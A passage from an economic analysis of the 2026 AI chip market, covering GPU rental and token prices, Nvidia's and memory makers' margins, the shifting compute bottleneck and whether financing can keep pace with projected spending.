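- Nvidia and partners such as Firmus are adding more than 600 megawatts, mostly for contracts of one to three years.
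- New American export rules have left about 300 megawatts, which foreign customers had been renting, without a tenant.
- SpaceX is building 3 gigawatts and plans to rent some of it out on short contracts.

The first two total 0.9 GW, only about 5 percent of the roughly 18 GW of AI chips that companies bought in 2026. They could still move prices because so few chips were available to rent. According to SemiAnalysis, for most of the year labs and hyperscalers had used their better access to finance to reserve nearly all new chips for five years. Smaller AI companies had almost nothing left to rent. They were limited by financing even though the industry as a whole was short of chips.

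In early December a buyer could reserve up to 20,000 GB300s for February 2027. SemiAnalysis also found that the number of deals rose as rents fell. That suggests supply was growing, since weaker demand would have reduced both deals and rents.

There are also some signs of weaker demand. Brokers say a few AI startups are quietly trying to rent out servers they no longer need, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, from the same outlet, describes a sudden surplus. But some unused hardware is waiting for electricity, as Sterling (2026) notes in *Bubble or Boom?*, so it isn't evidence of a glut.

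Elon Musk replied that rents were still rising sharply for large groups of chips with fast networks, and falling only for groups of fewer than 5,000 with slower networks. He also appealed for GB300s that were already running, so that SpaceX could use them for its own AI model, Grok. Musk's company is one of the largest companies renting out chips, so it benefits from high rents. The 50,000 H200s offered cheaply also seem to contradict him, though they are an older chip. But his appeal suggests that chips available immediately were still scarce, even as the price of chips for 2027 fell.

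Other GPU rental prices were mixed that month, with the B300 falling 5.7 percent to $10.85 an hour in the week to 28 November and the B200 rising 4.7 percent to $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At roughly 1.9 kilowatts per GPU, $9.52 an hour is about $44 million per megawatt a year, so short-term rents remained far above cost.

### Usage limits and token prices

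AI labs sell access to their models by the token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word. A lab without enough chips has to limit customers' use or raise its prices. In the spring, Anthropic tightened its usage limits at peak hours. Oracle reported in June that 97.5 percent of its GPUs were in use.

By the autumn, however, token prices were falling while GPU rents rose (Phillips, 2026, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*). According to Parekh, Anthropic's token prices have fallen 49 percent since late August, and B200 rents have risen 48 percent.

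A lab renting GPUs at market prices would have needed each one to produce 2.9 times as many tokens (1.48/0.51) to keep the same margin, which is a large gain for three months. Anthropic rents most of its capacity on longer contracts, which protects it from much of the increase in rental prices, and customers may have switched to its cheaper models. Still, a lab that had to turn many customers away would have little reason to accept half the price. The spring limits are better evidence of a severe shortage than anything the labs did in the autumn.

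### Who earns the scarcity rent

Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026, up 103 percent from a year earlier. Its operating income was $77.5 billion, or 67 percent of revenue. Its gross margin, about 75 percent, had barely changed in a year, so most of its profit comes from its lead over rivals, and the shortage has mainly let it sell everything it can make.

In August Nvidia forecast that its gross margin would drop to between 71 and 72 percent in the quarter to January 2027 and then recover. It expects revenue of $130 billion in that quarter, according to *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley 2026). At a margin of 71.5 percent, its cost of sales would rise by 27 percent while revenue rose by 12 percent. About $4.3 billion that would have been gross profit at an unchanged margin would go to suppliers instead.

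The dip in Nvidia's margin comes from expensive memory, so it is evidence that one part of the accelerator has become scarcer. A falling margin can also mean that a company is cutting prices to find buyers, but Nvidia was planning to raise its prices. It told customers to expect increases of more than 15 percent on Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems from the start of 2027. With costs unchanged, a 15 percent increase would lift the margin from 71.5 to about 75 percent, which fits the forecast that the dip will be temporary. Having to abandon the increase would be a much better sign of weak demand than the dip is.

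Memory makers have gained the most from the shortage. In the quarter to May 2026, Micron's prices rose about 60 percent, while the amount of memory it sold rose only a few percent. Because the higher prices brought almost no extra output, nearly all of the price increase was scarcity rent. It accounted for about $15.6 billion of Micron's $41.5 billion in revenue, and the company's gross margin reached 85 percent. SK Hynix had an operating margin of 76 percent.

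Owners of powered buildings have gained much less. Digital Realty, a large data-centre landlord, raised the rent on small leases from $247 to $280 per kilowatt per month. The increase adds about $400,000 per megawatt a year, roughly 1 percent of what a megawatt of chips earns on a short contract. Landlords may be able to charge more as old leases end, but if power had been the tightest limit in 2026, they should have received more of the profit.

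Server makers, by contrast, pass on the cost of parts but sell nothing scarce of their own. Dell's gross margin fell by 3.3 percentage points to 17.8 percent.

Nvidia also had far more cash than it could spend on making chips. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the quarter, nearly half of TSMC's capital spending budget for the whole year. But its customers had less money to spare. In the previous quarter, the amount they owed Nvidia for delivered chips had risen by 55 percent. Nvidia's operating cash flow was only $24.1 billion, compared with $59.7 billion of net income. Large deliveries late in the quarter could explain some of this, but Nvidia was in effect lending more to its customers.

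### How the bottleneck moved

CNAS quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying of the bottleneck, "It goes back and forth. Right now, again, it's chips." Chip rental prices are a partly independent check on such claims.

| Period | Said to be the limit | What prices and deliveries showed |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Packaging | H100s above $9 an hour; waits of eight to eleven months |
| 2024 and 2025 | Power | H100 rents fell until October 2025; Microsoft had chips it couldn't plug in |
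| 2026 | Chips, including memory | Rents rose even for old chips; memory makers' margins passed 75 percent |
| From autumn 2026 | Credit, for weaker builders | Neocloud bonds yielded over 17 percent; some rents fell |

H100 rental prices stopped falling in late 2025, just as TSMC's N3 factories filled up. That supports CNAS's view that chips replaced power as the main limit around then. The earlier fall in prices is weaker evidence that power was the main limit before, because the arrival of new Blackwell chips and many small clouds' overbuying of H100s could also have lowered prices.

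Tunguz gives a different order, with memory and flash storage running short in 2024 and 2025, CPUs in late 2025 and hard drives in 2026. He argues that each shortage draws money away from the next component, whose makers then invest too little. This fits the memory makers' low investment in 2023 and 2024.

Epoch AI's 2024 study of scaling covered a narrower question, how large a single training run could be by 2030, and concluded that one about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would be possible. It was right that power would be the first limit, but chips became the tighter one by 2026, much earlier than the study suggested. It expected the chip shortage to be mainly in packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Both did run short, but so did N3 wafers. The study considered whether companies would choose to spend the hundreds of billions of dollars such a run would require, but not whether lenders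 would provide the money.

### What each side predicted

CNAS wrote in May that chip production would probably limit the buildout for at least another year. That prediction held up well for six months, as rents rose and TSMC forecast in October that supply would be even tighter in 2027. Rents fell in November, which is the first real evidence against the prediction, but the fall is still small.

CNAS uses the shortage to argue against selling chips to China, since during a shortage every chip exported leaves one fewer for American companies. CEPA, another Washington think tank that favours export controls, says the danger is too little supply rather than a bubble. Much of the evidence for a shortage also comes from chipmakers and cloud companies, which benefit when customers order early and investors believe demand is strong. The rents are harder to dismiss because renters paid them.

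Epoch AI, which has no obvious stake in the answer, concluded in August that financing was unlikely to hold back the leading labs soon. That has held up for Anthropic, the only lab it studied, but Anthropic's revenue was growing faster than any rival's. The conclusion looks less secure for OpenAI, given SB Energy's shelved share sale.

Epoch AI also expected later deals to become larger and cheaper if the first ones performed well. SpaceX's chip lease was larger than the loan for Anthropic's TPUs but more expensive, partly because interest rates on government bonds had risen and SpaceX had no guarantee like Broadcom's.

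Yu took the opposite view a few weeks later, arguing in September that financing had become the bottleneck and that the worst risk was debt that outlasts customers' contracts. That risk made lenders nervous about CoreWeave in October. Yu's examples come mostly from poorer countries. In Kenya, a $1 billion data centre involving Microsoft stalled over payment guarantees and the amount of power it needed, while a $378 million loan for three data centres in Indonesia went ahead in local currency. Yu has spent two decades financing expensive assets and may be inclined to see finance as decisive, but the prediction held up well for the companies it applies to.

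*AI infrastructure supply and demand* made the most specific forecast. In late August it named memory as the current limit and electricity as the next one from 2027, and predicted that a lack of financing rather than a lack of demand would end the boom. Neoclouds then had $45 billion to $50 billion of cash and available credit, enough for less than a third of the $165 billion to $175 billion of building that their signed contracts required. The market for their bonds collapsed within two months.

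None of these forecasts of a money shortage has yet come true for the industry as a whole. If one had, chipmakers would be losing orders that nobody else took up, but in November Nvidia raised its growth forecast for the year to January 2028 from 70 to 75 percent. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, had said that supply limited growth to 70 percent while demand was growing by roughly 100 percent. On those figures, customers wanted about 18 percent more than Nvidia could deliver (2/1.7), and at 75 percent growth the gap shrinks to 14 percent. Nvidia has an incentive to exaggerate demand, so the true gap may be smaller, and even a modest loss of buyers could close it.

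### When growth outruns the money

The amount of compute bought in a year equals spending multiplied by compute per dollar. Spending therefore has to grow by

growth in spending = growth in compute / growth in performance per dollar

If compute grows threefold a year and performance per dollar grows 1.4-fold, spending has to grow about 2.1-fold a year. From CNAS's figure of $700 billion for 2026, it would reach $1.5 trillion in 2027 and $3.2 trillion in 2028.

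The starting point is now closer to $800 billion for the five largest companies. The threefold growth is probably too high. Dividing Epoch AI's estimate of 2.5-fold growth by 1.4 gives spending growth of 79 percent. The four hyperscalers planned to spend 78 percent more in 2026 than in 2025, so the formula describes the recent past well.

CEPA puts growth in demand at fivefold a year, which would require about $10 trillion of spending in 2028, nearly a third of American GDP. That growth rate is close to estimates for the largest training runs, which have grown much faster than total compute, so it is a poor guide to how much companies will buy.

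The last row of the table below is a rough estimate of what the five companies could raise. It uses the earlier assumptions about dividends and 29 percent growth in operating cash flow. To these it adds bond sales, using Goldman's forecasts for 2026 and 2027 and an assumed $600 billion for 2028. Leases, share sales and separate financing companies add an assumed $100 billion, $150 billion and $200 billion.

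| Trillions of dollars | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending if compute grows threefold a year | 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| Spending if compute grows 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Spending if compute doubles | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Money the five companies could raise | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

If chips were unlimited and compute tripled each year, the five companies would run out of money during 2027. If compute grew 2.5-fold each year, they could just afford it in 2027 but would be about $600 billion short in 2028. To close that gap with bonds, they would have to sell $1.2 trillion of them in one year, 60 percent of what all American companies normally sell. If compute only doubled each year, they would have enough money throughout.

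Faster growth in cash flow would reduce the 2028 shortfall, but even growth of 40 percent a year would leave it at nearly $400 billion.

Higher chip prices would make the buildout reach its financing limit sooner. Chips and servers make up about three-quarters of the cost of a gigawatt, so Nvidia's 15 percent price increase, if other suppliers matched it, would add about $160 billion to the cost of 2.5-fold growth in 2027. That increase alone would push the total above what the five companies could raise.

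Chip supply may not allow such growth anyway. In June JPMorgan estimated that shipments of AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027, or 43 percent, according to Parekh. With that increase in shipments, the average chip would have to be 1.75 times as powerful as in 2026 for compute to grow 2.5-fold, and 2.1 times as powerful for it to triple. A quick switch to Vera Rubin could deliver the 1.75-fold gain, but a 2.1-fold gain looks difficult.

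SemiAnalysis expects spending to fall before then. In late November it forecast a 28 percent drop in worldwide accelerator spending, to $758 billion in 2028, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达GPU现需求下滑信号，马斯克公开求购* (2026). That implies about $1.05 trillion in 2027. With performance per dollar still improving 1.4-fold, companies would buy about as much new compute in 2028 as in 2027, just as the N3 factories that TSMC approved during the shortage reach full output.
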